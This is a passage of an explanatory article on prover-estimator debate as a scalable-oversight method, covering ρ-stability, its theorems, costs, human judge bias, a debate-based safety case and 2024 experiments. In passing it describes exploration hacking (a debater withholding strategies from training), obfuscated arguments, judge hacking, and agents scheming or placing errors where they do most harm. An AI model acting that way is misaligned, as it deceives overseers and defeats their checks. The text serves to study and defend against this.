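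Alice now picks a subclaim that Bob gave a 90 percent chance of being true. Nine times out of ten it is true, and Bob's estimate is off by 0.1. She breaks it into ten more subclaims. Bob says there is a 90 percent chance that they are all true and a 10 percent chance that exactly one is false, which gives each a 1 percent chance of being false. If the judge decides one of these, Bob will usually be off by only 0.01.

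Alice might try calling Bob's figure too low every time. In 99 debates out of 100 she would be right and gain 0.01, for a total of 0.99. In the remaining debate the subclaim would be false and she would lose 0.99, so on average she would gain nothing. Bob is safe because his errors in the two directions cancel out. Their small size alone would not protect him, because the stakes rise from round to round.

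In OpenAI's debates, the judge had to accept an argument if nobody could show a flaw in it, so breaking even did not help the honest side. In prover-estimator debate, Alice receives an opening reward only to the extent that Bob agrees with her answer. If he gives her claim no chance of being true, she starts with no reward and still has none if she then breaks even.

### How stable an argument has to be

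Bob could use the same tactic against a true claim. Suppose all ten of Alice's subclaims are true, but Bob says the main claim is false and one of the ten must be wrong, so he gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim. With 1,000 subclaims, he would be off by only 0.001 on each. Alice could still show that he was wrong, but she would gain very little.

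Alice therefore needs an argument in which Bob cannot be badly wrong about the conclusion while being nearly right about every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property ρ-stability. Write z* for the correct answers to the subclaims, z for a set of answers drawn from Bob's probabilities, and M for the agreed rule that turns these answers into an answer to the main claim. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way that Bob's probabilities might depend on each other:

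if P(zᵢ ≠ z*ᵢ) ≤ ε for every subclaim i, then P(M(z) ≠ M(z*)) ≤ ρ × ε

In words, if Bob is off by at most ε on each subclaim, he can be off by at most ρ times ε on the main claim. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. The value depends both on the rule and on how many of the subclaims are true:

| Rule | True subclaims | Errors needed to change the answer | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 must be true | 10 | 1 | 10 |
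| Most of 99 must be true | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Most of 99 must be true | 66 | 17 | about 3.9 |
| Most of 99 must be true | 90 | 41 | about 2.2 |

In each of these cases, ρ is the number of true subclaims divided by the number of errors needed. It is always at least 1 if the conclusion depends on the subclaims at all, because Bob can always say there is some chance that enough of them are false together.

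Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ matches fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how much of its input a procedure must read. ρ is also related to the robustness that Chen and colleagues require for a single prover. Li and colleagues calculate that ρ is at most 100 if errors in up to 1 percent of the human answers don't change the result.

In the pull request debate, a stable argument might consist of many tests of the code. Bob may doubt that any one test proves much, but together the tests can still show that the code probably works. An honest programmer who relied on a single long chain of reasoning would probably lose, even if the code were correct.

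### The error in the first version

The June 2025 version defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Its definition limited the effect of small changes in Bob's *conditional* probabilities, meaning the chance he gives a subclaim given how the earlier ones turned out. The corrected definition uses *marginal* probabilities, meaning the overall chance he gives each subclaim. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error.

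The difference between marginal and conditional probabilities matters when Bob's doubts are correlated. Suppose 99 papers are all sound, and the conclusion needs most of them to be. Bob says there is a 90 percent chance that all 99 are sound and a 10 percent chance that all 99 are unsound. His marginal probability for each paper is 90 percent, so he is off by 10 percentage points. His conditional probabilities are much further off, because given that the first paper is unsound, he gives each of the others no chance of being sound.

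The old definition considered only estimates whose conditional probabilities were all close to the truth, so it didn't limit the damage an estimate like this could do. But Alice finds an error of at most 0.1 wherever she looks. Bob can do even more damage by saying there is a 20 percent chance that 50 of the papers, chosen at random, are unsound. He is still off by only about 0.1 on each paper, but by 0.2 on the conclusion.

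In their June 2025 account, Brown-Cohen and Irving asked for arguments in which 90 percent belief in each subclaim justified, say, 95 percent belief in the main claim. A majority vote does this if the doubts are independent, because they tend to cancel out. If all the subclaims may be false together, the main claim deserves no more confidence than they do. Under the corrected definition, Bob's error can therefore stay the same or grow by a factor of up to ρ at each level, and the guarantees weaken as the tree gets deeper.

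### The main theorem

The theorem concerns a debate with d levels, in which Alice breaks each claim into q subclaims. The question is n symbols long, and V is Alice's total reward. The theorem has one part for an honest Alice and one for a dishonest Alice.

**Completeness.** Suppose Alice answers truthfully, can answer every subclaim correctly and has a ρ-stable argument. Then, whatever Bob does and however much computation he uses:

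E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

The E stands for an average over the random draws.

**Soundness.** For any strategy that Alice adopts and any margin η above zero, there is a strategy for Bob such that:

E[V] < P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

The average is now over the questions as well as the draws. Bob's strategy can be a circuit of size at most proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where each gate may query Alice's strategy.

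With ρ = 4 and six levels, an honest Alice can secure a reward of 1/4⁷, or 1/16,384. If she always lies, Bob can keep her reward below η, which can be arbitrarily small if he has enough computation. If she lies on half the questions, he can limit her to about half the honest reward.

The soundness part does not require stability. Even if Alice breaks an easy question into subclaims that nobody can answer, and her argument depends on every one of them, Bob can still stop her from benefiting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. The honest prover loses when the only arguments for a true claim are unstable.

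Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, wrote that she had always considered obfuscation a problem of completeness. The theorem improves on rejecting every doubtful argument, because it shows that the protocol can accept some very large honest ones. How much this helps depends on how many true claims have stable arguments.

### Rising stakes protect an honest prover

The completeness proof depends on how fast the stakes rise. Alice's opening reward is at most 1/ρ^(d+1). The first round multiplies her gains and losses by 1/ρ^d, each later round uses a factor ρ times larger than the one before, and the judge's verdict has a factor of 1. With ρ = 4 and two levels (d = 2), the stakes are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

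Suppose Alice's claim is true. If Bob admits this, she receives the whole opening reward of 1/64, or about 0.0156 points. But he says that the claim has only a 20 percent chance of being true, which cuts her expected opening reward to 0.0031 and saves him 0.0125. Alice calls his figure too low and gives her subclaims. Bob now has three options:

- He can tell the truth about the subclaims. The main claim then comes out true, and Alice gains (1 − 0.2)/16 = 0.05.
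- He can keep the main claim at 20 percent for one more round. Since the argument is 4-stable and he is off by 0.8 on the main claim, he must be off by at least 0.2 on some subclaim. Alice picks that subclaim. If he then tells the truth about its parts, she gains at least 0.2/4 = 0.05.
- He can lie in both rounds. By the same reasoning, he must be off by at least 0.05 on some claim at the bottom. Alice takes that claim to the judge and gains at least 0.05.

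With each option, Bob loses at least 0.05 points to save 0.0125. Splitting the correction between rounds does not help, because the errors he removes and the errors he passes down add up to the same loss. If his initial error is e, his net loss is at least e × (1/ρ^d − 1/ρ^(d+1)), which here is 0.0375. So Bob's best reply to an honest Alice is to be honest too.

Alice can follow this strategy only if she knows the answer to every subclaim, since she has to recognise where Bob is furthest from the truth.

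### Probabilities that a dishonest prover cannot beat

The soundness proof requires only that Alice be unable to distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, so Bob does not need to know the right answers.

Suppose Alice receives a question, some subclaims, Bob's probabilities and a list of answers, which are either the correct ones or a random draw from Bob's probabilities. A test tries to tell the two kinds of list apart, using Alice's strategy a limited number of times. Bob's probabilities are δ-indistinguishable from the truth if, for every such test, the average results for the two kinds of list differ by less than δ.

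Alice's method of winning is one of these tests, because calculating what she would earn from a list requires only the direction she would name, the subclaim she would choose, and some arithmetic. If the answers came from Bob's probabilities, she could not expect to profit from calling those probabilities too high or too low. If she did profit when the answers were correct, her choices could be used to tell the two kinds of list apart. So she can expect to earn less than 2δ in any round, and less than (2d + 1) × δ on top of her opening reward. Setting δ to η/(2d + 1) gives the bound in the theorem.

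Bob also has to limit the opening reward. If Alice cannot distinguish his first probability from the truth, his estimate will agree with her answers about as often as the truth does, so her share of the opening reward depends on how often she is right.

The remaining step is to show that Bob can find such probabilities without much more computation than Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use online gradient descent, which improves an estimate through a series of small corrections. Bob starts by treating every combination of answers to the q subclaims as equally likely. Whenever some test distinguishes his estimates from the truth, he adjusts them to reduce the difference that test detects. Suppose Alice calls Bob's figure of 50 percent too low for a certain group of subclaims, and 80 percent of them are true. The correction raises his figure whenever she would call it too low, so she soon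 gains nothing by doing so.

A standard result limits the number of corrections to roughly 2^(2q)/δ². Bob's finished strategy is the list of corrections, which he can apply by consulting Alice's strategy at each one. Since he must write out a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers, the total includes a factor of 2^(3q).

### A strategy that nobody can compute

As Brown-Cohen and colleagues state, the proof's procedure for building this Bob cannot be run. Each correction compares his estimates with the correct answers, and finding those would take exponential computation for hard subclaims. The procedure serves only to show that a fairly small circuit with the right behaviour exists.

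Training would have to find Bob's strategy from the rewards in actual debates, and the theorem does not show that it would succeed or how long it would take. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, the researcher Jacob Pfau suggested that the existence of a small circuit might be too weak a result to matter in practice. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, have since tried to train language models with the protocol.

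The proof also builds Bob's strategy for one particular Alice, and he may need different corrections if she changes her strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first, Bob replies as well as possible, and Alice could not have gained by committing to a different one. For training, they suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that her rewards come from debates against an opponent who has adapted to her.

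Their second theorem assumes that on nearly all questions Alice has a stable argument and can answer its subclaims. In any such equilibrium, even an approximate one, she then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. If ε is 1 percent, she is right on more than 95 percent of them.

The proof compares two rewards for Alice. She could get at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1) by answering honestly. If she answers a fraction γ of the questions wrongly, a good reply by Bob limits her reward to at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η. She would therefore do better to switch to honesty unless γ is small. The comparison works only if η is smaller than the reward itself, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues set it to ε/ρ^(d+1).

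They add that developers could tell whether training had succeeded from Alice's average reward, which would fall below a known threshold if she could not find stable arguments that she understood. However, a dishonest Alice could also earn a high reward if Bob had learned to estimate badly, so the test depends on Bob estimating well.

### What the protocol costs

If Bob chose subclaims at random in an ordinary recursive debate with q^d leaves, he would find a single false leaf about once in q^d debates. In prover-estimator debate, the difference in reward between honesty and lying is about 1/ρ^d, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that training would get a useful signal after about ρ^d debates. When the argument is stable, ρ^d can be much smaller than q^d.

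Suppose each claim depends on a majority of nine subclaims, all of them true. It would take five errors to change the result, so ρ is 9/5, or 1.8. With six levels there are 531,441 leaves, but 1.8⁶ is only about 34. Human judges would also have far less to do, since the judge decides one claim in each debate.

However, doubly-efficient debate already needs only about one human judgement. Recursion is supposed to save the work of writing out and checking all q^d leaves, and it does so only if Bob's estimates take less work than that.

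Here the bound is much less favourable. It contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about 134 million for nine subclaims. In the equilibrium theorem, η is proportional to 1/ρ^(d+1), so dividing by η² adds a factor of ρ^(2d+2). The table gives the product of these two factors for the majority of nine, omitting the smaller factors and the unknown constant.

| Levels | Leaves in the full argument | Debates (ρ^d) | Size of Bob's circuit (2^(3q) × ρ^(2d+2)) |
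|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 531,441 | 34 | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 130,000 | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 30 | 4 × 10²⁸ | 46 million | 9 × 10²³ |

With six levels, writing out the whole argument would take far less work. For a single debate, the work needed for Bob's estimates falls below the number of leaves only at 20 levels, when the argument has about 10¹⁹ leaves. Multiplying by the number of debates raises this threshold to 46 levels and about 10⁴⁴ leaves.

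The formula therefore gives three conditions for a saving, as the tree gets deeper:

- To need fewer debates than random search, ρ must be below q. A conjunctive argument fails this condition, because its ρ equals q.
- For the estimates in one debate to cost less than the full argument, ρ² must be below q.
- For the estimates in all the debates together to cost less, ρ³ must be below q.

The number of subclaims, q, also has to stay small. If 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, ρ is about 3.9 and ρ³ is about 59, so all three conditions hold. But with 99 subclaims, 2^(3q) is about 10⁸⁹, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a constant that does not grow with the question. In their setting the number of levels grows only with the logarithm of n, so the saving is polynomial. An argument with n³ leaves might be reduced to something like n², but an exponentially long argument would remain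 infeasible.

The bound on the size of Bob's circuit is only an upper limit, and a trained model might estimate probabilities well with far less computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how small the circuit could be.

### A simpler protocol for the same arguments

In October 2026, four of the six authors published a protocol that avoids the computationally demanding estimates. Li and colleagues have Alice answer true or false to each of her subclaims. Bob then either shows that her argument is too unstable, in which case she loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random to debate further. He only has to understand how the conclusion depends on her answers, not whether any of them are right.

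Bob picks some subclaims more often than others. Suppose Alice's claim is true if a key fact holds and at least two of three tests succeeded, and she says that all four subclaims are true. If she is lying about the main claim, either the key fact is false or at least two of the tests failed. Bob gives the key fact a weight of 1 and each test a weight of ½, so that every set of errors that could make her claim false has a total weight of at least 1. The weights add up to 2.5, which is the value of ρ. He chooses in proportion to the weights, so he picks the key fact 40 percent of the time and each test 20 percent of the time. Whichever way Alice is lying, he has at least a 40 percent chance of picking a false subclaim. If he picked all four equally often, he would find a false key fact only 25 percent of the time.

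In general, the smallest total weight that works is ρ, and Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ. After d levels, he has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of ending at a false leaf, where the judge rules against Alice. For a six-level tree with 4,096 leaves and ρ = 2.5, this minimum is one debate in 244, and 1,122 debates would give him a 99 percent chance of catching her at least once.

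An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses one of these debates, so one loss is enough to reject a claim. This holds only if the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge rejected one true leaf in 100, an honest Alice would almost certainly lose at least one of 1,122 debates.

Li and colleagues' protocol also has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, which prevents Alice from gaining an advantage on average over many questions and in which Bob's best strategy depends on hers. In the new protocol, Bob can catch a false answer to any individual question by following the same instructions whatever Alice does. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that neither can do better by lying, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

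They also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. Suppose a checker tests Alice's tree of claims by asking human judges about m of its leaves, and each step in the tree has sensitivity at least ρ. Some other set of human answers would always reverse the conclusion, yet the checker would have at most an m/ρ^d chance of noticing the difference. To be right 99 percent of the time, the checker must ask about at least 0.98 × ρ^d leaves. The bound holds even if an honest Bob helps the checker and both can see the whole tree.

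The proof assumes that the leaves are all different questions and, like doubly-efficient debate, treats human judgement as an oracle. Methods that look inside the computation can get around limits like this, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could apply them to human judgement, because that would more or less require reading the code that produces it. They suggest looking for a weaker assumption about human judgement, or for a way to use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice and that Alice's computation is limited.

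## Which arguments are stable enough, and what else the guarantee assumes

The value of prover-estimator debate for training depends on how many true claims have stable arguments and on several assumptions about the debaters and the judge.

### Working out ρ

Suppose Alice supports a true claim with five true subclaims, and the agreed rule is that a majority vote of the subclaims decides the claim. Bob wants to cast doubt on the claim while keeping his probability for each subclaim within 6 percentage points of the truth. He can then give each subclaim at most a 6 percent chance of being false, so a draw from his probabilities contains at most 5 × 0.06 = 0.3 false subclaims on average. The main claim is false only when at least three subclaims are false, which can happen in at most 0.3/3, or 10 percent, of draws.

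Bob can reach this limit. Five subclaims form ten possible groups of three, and each subclaim belongs to six of them. If he gives every group a 1 percent chance of being the false one, each subclaim has a 6 percent chance of being false and the main claim has a 10 percent chance. The error grows from 6 points to 10, so ρ is 10/6, or 5/3.

If a proof needs all five of its steps, one false step breaks it. Bob can say there is a 30 percent chance that exactly one step is false, with each step equally likely to be the false one. He is again off by 6 points on each step, but by 30 on the conclusion, so ρ is 5.

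Now suppose the claim rests on a literature review in which two thirds of the studies favour a drug. With 12 studies, eight favour it, and Bob has to discount two of those to reduce the majority to a tie. If he is off by 6 percentage points on each of the eight, he discounts 0.48 studies on average, so the conclusion fails in at most 24 percent of draws, and ρ is 4.

The table applies these values to a tree in which every claim on six successive levels has the same kind of support. Finding a single false leaf takes about q⁶ debates with random search, where q is the number of subclaims per claim, and about ρ⁶ with a protocol that exploits stability.

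| Argument | Errors needed | ρ | Debates using stability (ρ⁶) | Debates by random search (q⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five, all true | 3 | 5/3 | 21 | 15,625 |
| Majority of 12, eight true | 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 2,985,984 |
| All five steps needed | 1 | 5 | 15,625 | 15,625 |

For the five-step proof, there is no gain over random search. The review needs far fewer debates, but Bob's estimates take more work than this saves. By the bound in the theorem, the estimates for all the debates together take less work than the full argument only if ρ³ is below q. The vote of five just meets this condition, since ρ³ is about 4.6. For the review, ρ³ is 64, which is too large.

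For a large review, ρ depends only on the size of the majority. If a share s of the studies favours the drug, ρ is s/(s − ½), which gives 2.25 for a 90 percent majority, 6 for 60 percent and 51 for 51 percent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to a check scientists commonly make, dropping each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. The 12-study review passes this check, because dropping a favourable study still leaves seven out of 11 in favour. The check rules out the most fragile arguments, but an argument that passes can still have a fairly high ρ.

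### An unstable question

In the 2025 discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, one participant gave an example of an unstable question, whether the largest human is male. Estimating how often a randomly chosen man is larger than a randomly chosen woman doesn't settle it, because the largest person comes from the extreme end of the range, where a small difference between the male and female averages matters much more.

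Suppose there are four billion men and four billion women, and the sizes of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If a random man is larger than a random woman 50 percent of the time, the largest person is equally likely to be male or female. At 55 percent, the chance that the largest person is male is about three in four, and at 60 percent it is about nine in ten. Around 50 percent, an error of one percentage point in the estimate changes that chance by five or six points, which is steep but not "roughly discontinuous", as the participant described it.

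Alice could instead cite several records of the largest people ever measured, which would support the answer without depending on a close comparison of averages. Stability is a property of the argument she chooses, so a question that looks unstable may still have a stable argument for its answer if she can find better evidence.

### Majority votes and independent evidence

The June 2025 version of the prover-estimator paper included a general method for making arguments stable. It adapts an idea John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable machines out of unreliable parts. For each question a human judge would have to answer, Alice finds several other questions that bear on it, and the majority answer to those questions replaces the original answer.

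If five pieces of evidence each have an independent 90 percent chance of supporting the correct answer, their majority is right 99.1 percent of the time. A majority of five such majorities, using 25 pieces of evidence, is wrong about six times in a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that with enough independent evidence for every question, taking majorities this way produces an argument that satisfies their original definition of stability.

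The July 2026 version leaves the theorem out. Its corrected definition allows Bob to correlate his doubts in any way he likes, so a vote can no longer reduce his errors. Five agreeing pieces of evidence still give a ρ of 5/3, whether or not they are independent, because this value comes from the size of the majority.

Independence still affects whether the vote gives the right answer. If all five pieces of evidence rely on the same faulty instrument, they may agree on a falsehood. According to the first version, anyone who uses voting to obtain stability needs independence for safety as well as for usefulness. The protocol doesn't check for independence, and the judge cannot establish it by answering more questions of the same kind, because that requires knowing how the evidence was produced.

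*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult when the evidence is research. Its example is ten papers by AI agents, each supporting the conclusion that a new AI system is not scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If each paper had an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong, all ten would be wrong about once in ten million cases. But the papers may all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. If that theory has a 5 percent chance of being false, and all ten papers fail without it, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 5 percent.

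Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique. Others come from the agents having the same training, or from the human reviewers having the same blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues add that papers may be dependent as a group even when every pair of them is independent. For example, tossing two fair coins gives three facts: how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

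They conclude that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this, since Bob can state that several subclaims are likely to fail together. But the debaters still need an agreed rule for getting from the subclaims to the main claim. If that rule is a majority vote and the evidence is correlated, the answer may be wrong even if Bob estimates every subclaim perfectly.

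### Whether the theorem solves the original problem

Beth Barnes and Christiano had described the problem in 2020. In the 2025 discussion, Barnes called it a big accomplishment to have stated the problem formally in a way that allowed meaningful proofs. But she did not think the work should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She also found the paper's title slightly misleading and expected it to change in the second version, but it did not.

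Jacob Pfau asked her to explain. He wrote that even if she already knew that obfuscation threatened only completeness, most other people who had heard of the problem presumably did not, so the paper should be significant news to them. Those readers did not know whether a dishonest debater could benefit from hiding a flaw so well that nobody could find it, and the soundness theorem resolves that question.

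Barnes replied that the protocol did not solve the examples in the original account. She and Christiano had asked how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

The values of ρ support her view of the examples. In the published physics trees, two subanswers together were supposed to imply each main answer. An honest argument of that form therefore has two subclaims and a ρ of 2, which gains nothing over random search. The proof behind a primality test also needs every step. Pfau's point holds for anyone whose main worry was that debate would reward lies. The two positions are compatible, and the practical disagreement is about how many useful truths the theorem doesn't cover.

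Barnes saw two broad kinds of hope. The first is that obfuscation rarely causes trouble in practice, for either of two reasons:

- Obfuscated arguments may be hard to build for arbitrary claims. Barnes thought it plausible that her own recipe would fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together.
- Whatever the debaters know may usually have a compact and stable argument. She thought counterexamples were easy to find, and mentioned Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate without examples of translated text. But such cases may be rare, and the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence.

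The second hope is for a protocol that can tell whether a debate follows the structure of what the debaters understand. When it does, the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. The primality argument follows that structure, but the factoring argument does not. A protocol that recognised this difference could accept some honest arguments that are both long and unstable. It would still not draw out everything a model knows, because some of that knowledge may have no argument a person could follow.

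Pfau proposed a set of test questions, which he called "proof advice", to find out how often stable arguments exist. Each question is whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics does not settle the question. The honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

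He chose these questions as a stand-in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next. He already expected language models to carry over some of their skill from checkable problems to less well-defined ones. The value of debate would then depend on how much effort it takes to make that skill more reliable.

Irving agreed that obfuscation needed more experiments, and thought most studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect it. Barnes favoured studies in which well-trained judges examine each debate closely and must reach the right answer very reliably. She argued that a study that aims only to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Obfuscation is unlikely to appear in such debates.

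### The prover must know her own subclaims

The completeness theorem also requires Alice to know the answer to every subclaim and every leaf. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument that meets this condition *A*-provable.

The condition excludes a trick that would otherwise make almost any argument stable. Mathematicians can encode a long list of true-or-false answers as a polynomial over a finite set of numbers. Changing one answer changes the polynomial's value at many points, so random checks can find a single error. A reply in the 2025 discussion pointed out that this would always supply plenty of evidence. But to compute the polynomial's value at a typical point, Alice may need every answer on the list, and getting them all takes at least as much work as writing out the whole argument.

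So an argument has to be stable and consist of things Alice knows, which may rule out many conclusions she reached by intuition.

### The estimator must know what the prover knows

Suppose Alice makes a 617-digit number by multiplying two primes, then claims that it has no factor below X and none above. She knows that it has a factor below X. If Bob doesn't know this, he may give even odds that her first claim is true. She can then say his estimate is too high, pick that claim to debate further, and gain half a point before the stakes are applied, even though his estimate was reasonable given what he knew.

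The soundness proof prevents this by letting Bob consult Alice's strategy throughout his calculation. If her choices reveal where the factor is, he can use them to correct his figure. One reader objected that the 2025 account did not explain why Alice could not hide a flaw from Bob. One of the protocol's designers agreed that they had not stated the assumption clearly, because they had worked with it for years. They had assumed that Alice and Bob would be copies of the same model, or similar models, and that Bob could see Alice's thoughts or her context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may find arguments that she can navigate but Bob cannot.

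In the simpler protocol of October 2026, Bob picks subclaims by their importance to the conclusion and does not need to estimate whether they are true. The protocol still requires an honest Alice to know her own subclaims, and still relies on the judge.

### Systematic errors in human judgement

Random mistakes by the judge tend to average out over many debates, but biases do not. A participant in the 2025 discussion imagined judges who always find gloomy claims improbable and cheerful ones probable. Alice can exploit such a bias because she writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue. Bob might defend himself by predicting the judge's biased answers, but those answers need not be consistent with each other, so Alice could catch him either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting himself.

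Because the stakes rise during the debate, a debater can gain more from a slight bias in the judge than from honesty. With ρ = 4 and six levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/16,384 of a point. Suppose she can steer the debate to a leaf where the judge is predictably biased by one percentage point, while Bob gives the true probability. At the final stakes she gains 0.01 points on average, about 160 times that much.

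The theorem's definition of the problem excludes this situation by assuming that only the correct answer has a full argument whose leaves human judges would accept. If people share a bias, a false answer may have such an argument too. Irving answered the question about gloomy claims by dividing safety into two parts. First, the full process, with every branch expanded and every leaf judged, must be safe even if its answers change slightly. Second, debate must reproduce that process or something close to it. Bias can make the first part fail whatever the debate protocol does. He added that many organisations plan to use such methods for automated safety research, and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

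Irving works at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. Its *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) sets out a possible defence for when people are wrong on a small fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which. Bob may declare certain kinds of question unreliable and replace the human answers with any he likes, as long as those questions make up no more than ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any such replacement.

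Bob cannot write out the list of questions he rejects because it would be far too long. Instead, the developers save a copy of him at the start and ask it about each question as it comes up. They also test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it does not reject too many. A weakness is that the copy has to decide which answers to distrust before it has seen how the debate develops.

It is also unclear which questions the fraction ε should be measured over. People may be right about 99 percent of the questions they normally face, while debaters trained to win steer towards strange questions, almost all of them in the other 1 percent. A reader raised the opposite problem, that if Bob may reject 1 percent of everything anyone might ask, he could reject every question relevant to a particular debate, and Alice could prove nothing. Measuring ε over the questions that actually arise in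 debates would avoid both problems, but someone would still have to show that people answer those questions well.

Another reader asked how to measure ε for questions without known answers. One suggestion in reply was to compare ordinary judges with larger teams that have more time and expertise. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress, then lower it a little. That would select a value that lets the system get things done, without showing that the value is safe.

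Some evidence suggests that earlier tests of oversight overstated how well human judges perform. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), reanalysed studies in which simple oversight methods had seemed effective and found that the judges probably did well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked. This advantage shrinks as models improve, and the judges' biases may then matter more.

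### Correct answers on average

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove only that the rewards push the debaters towards correct answers on average, not that the judge can tell who is right in each debate. Even if training makes 95 percent of the answers correct, the other 5 percent could be the ones that matter most.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, 2025) shows what a developer would have to add. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does research for the company that built it. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does what would take people one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

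The argument has four main claims:

| Claim | What it depends on | Evidence proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play debate well | The agent is not deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn more reward | No robust method yet |
| Playing well means giving mostly correct answers | No reward for obfuscation, stable arguments and good human judgement | A proof for the protocol, trial debates for human judgement, and nothing yet for stability |
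| The error rate stays low in use | Training continues while the agent works | A demonstration that this training is set up correctly |
| A low error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | Each mistake can do only limited damage | The restrictions on the agent and its data centre |

Exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them, is a problem for the first claim. For example, Bob might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. Buhl and colleagues suggest training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she had not been holding back.

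Buhl and colleagues address stability under the second claim, where they left the space for evidence blank. They thought a lack of stable arguments would make the protocol less useful more than it would make it dangerous, because the protocol would return no answer to a question without one. They wrote before the first prover-estimator paper appeared, and the proof they were relying on contained the error that Chen, Li and Xun later corrected.

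They also doubted whether arguments built from subclaims suit research at all, since good judgement about research may be hard to defend step by step. A term could also change meaning between subclaims without any single judge noticing, and they did not think prover-estimator debate ruled this out. They expected good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish.

The fourth claim is needed because the guarantee holds only on average. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent makes its errors wherever they do the most harm. If it takes 10,000 actions and gets 1 percent of them wrong, the company must show that no 100 actions, however well coordinated, could cause a disaster. The sketch therefore needs the offline data centre and the regular resets, and would not cover a system for which one bad action could be catastrophic.

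The company would also have the agent's final paper debated several times and use it only if it passed every time. If a false paper had an independent 10 percent chance of passing each debate, it would pass five in a row once in 100,000 cases. But every debate would use the same models and the same kind of judge, so a flaw missed in one debate may be missed in all of them.

Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who include three of the four people who wrote the sketch, argue that splitting up a safety assessment leaves some questions that still need difficult judgement, such as how much can be learned about one model from an experiment on another. Experts may disagree about these questions, but existing protocols assume that one person can answer each correctly. Splitting the assessment up still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody has established whether they do. Bowkis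 and colleagues suggest testing this on problems that experts can judge and other people cannot, and on finished research whose results the AI system has not yet seen.

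## What experiments with AI debaters show

Experiments with language models suggest that an opponent often helps a weak judge, and that debate can slow some kinds of cheating during training. None has properly tested obfuscation, which would require cases where both debaters know that a conclusion is false but neither can find the flaw in the argument for it. Irving's 2025 complaint that most studies were too weak to detect the problem still applies to the main experiments of 2026.

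Many of these experiments ran into judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors, for example by sounding very confident. A better judge would prevent this, but an obfuscated argument can defeat an honest opponent even if the judge never makes a mistake.

### The experiments of 2024

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used much the same design as Michael and colleagues' debates between people, with the story hidden from the judge. Two copies of the language model GPT-4-Turbo argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Each debater wrote 16 versions of every argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive.

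| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5 percent of the time, so debate closed much, but not all, of the gap. Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This was encouraging, because training a debater to win also makes it more persuasive. But false claims were hard to conceal in this task, as in the earlier reading studies.

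Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate helps a judge that has the same information as the debaters but is less capable. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections, covering reading, mathematics, logic, science and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro models were the debaters, and four models of varying ability were the judges.

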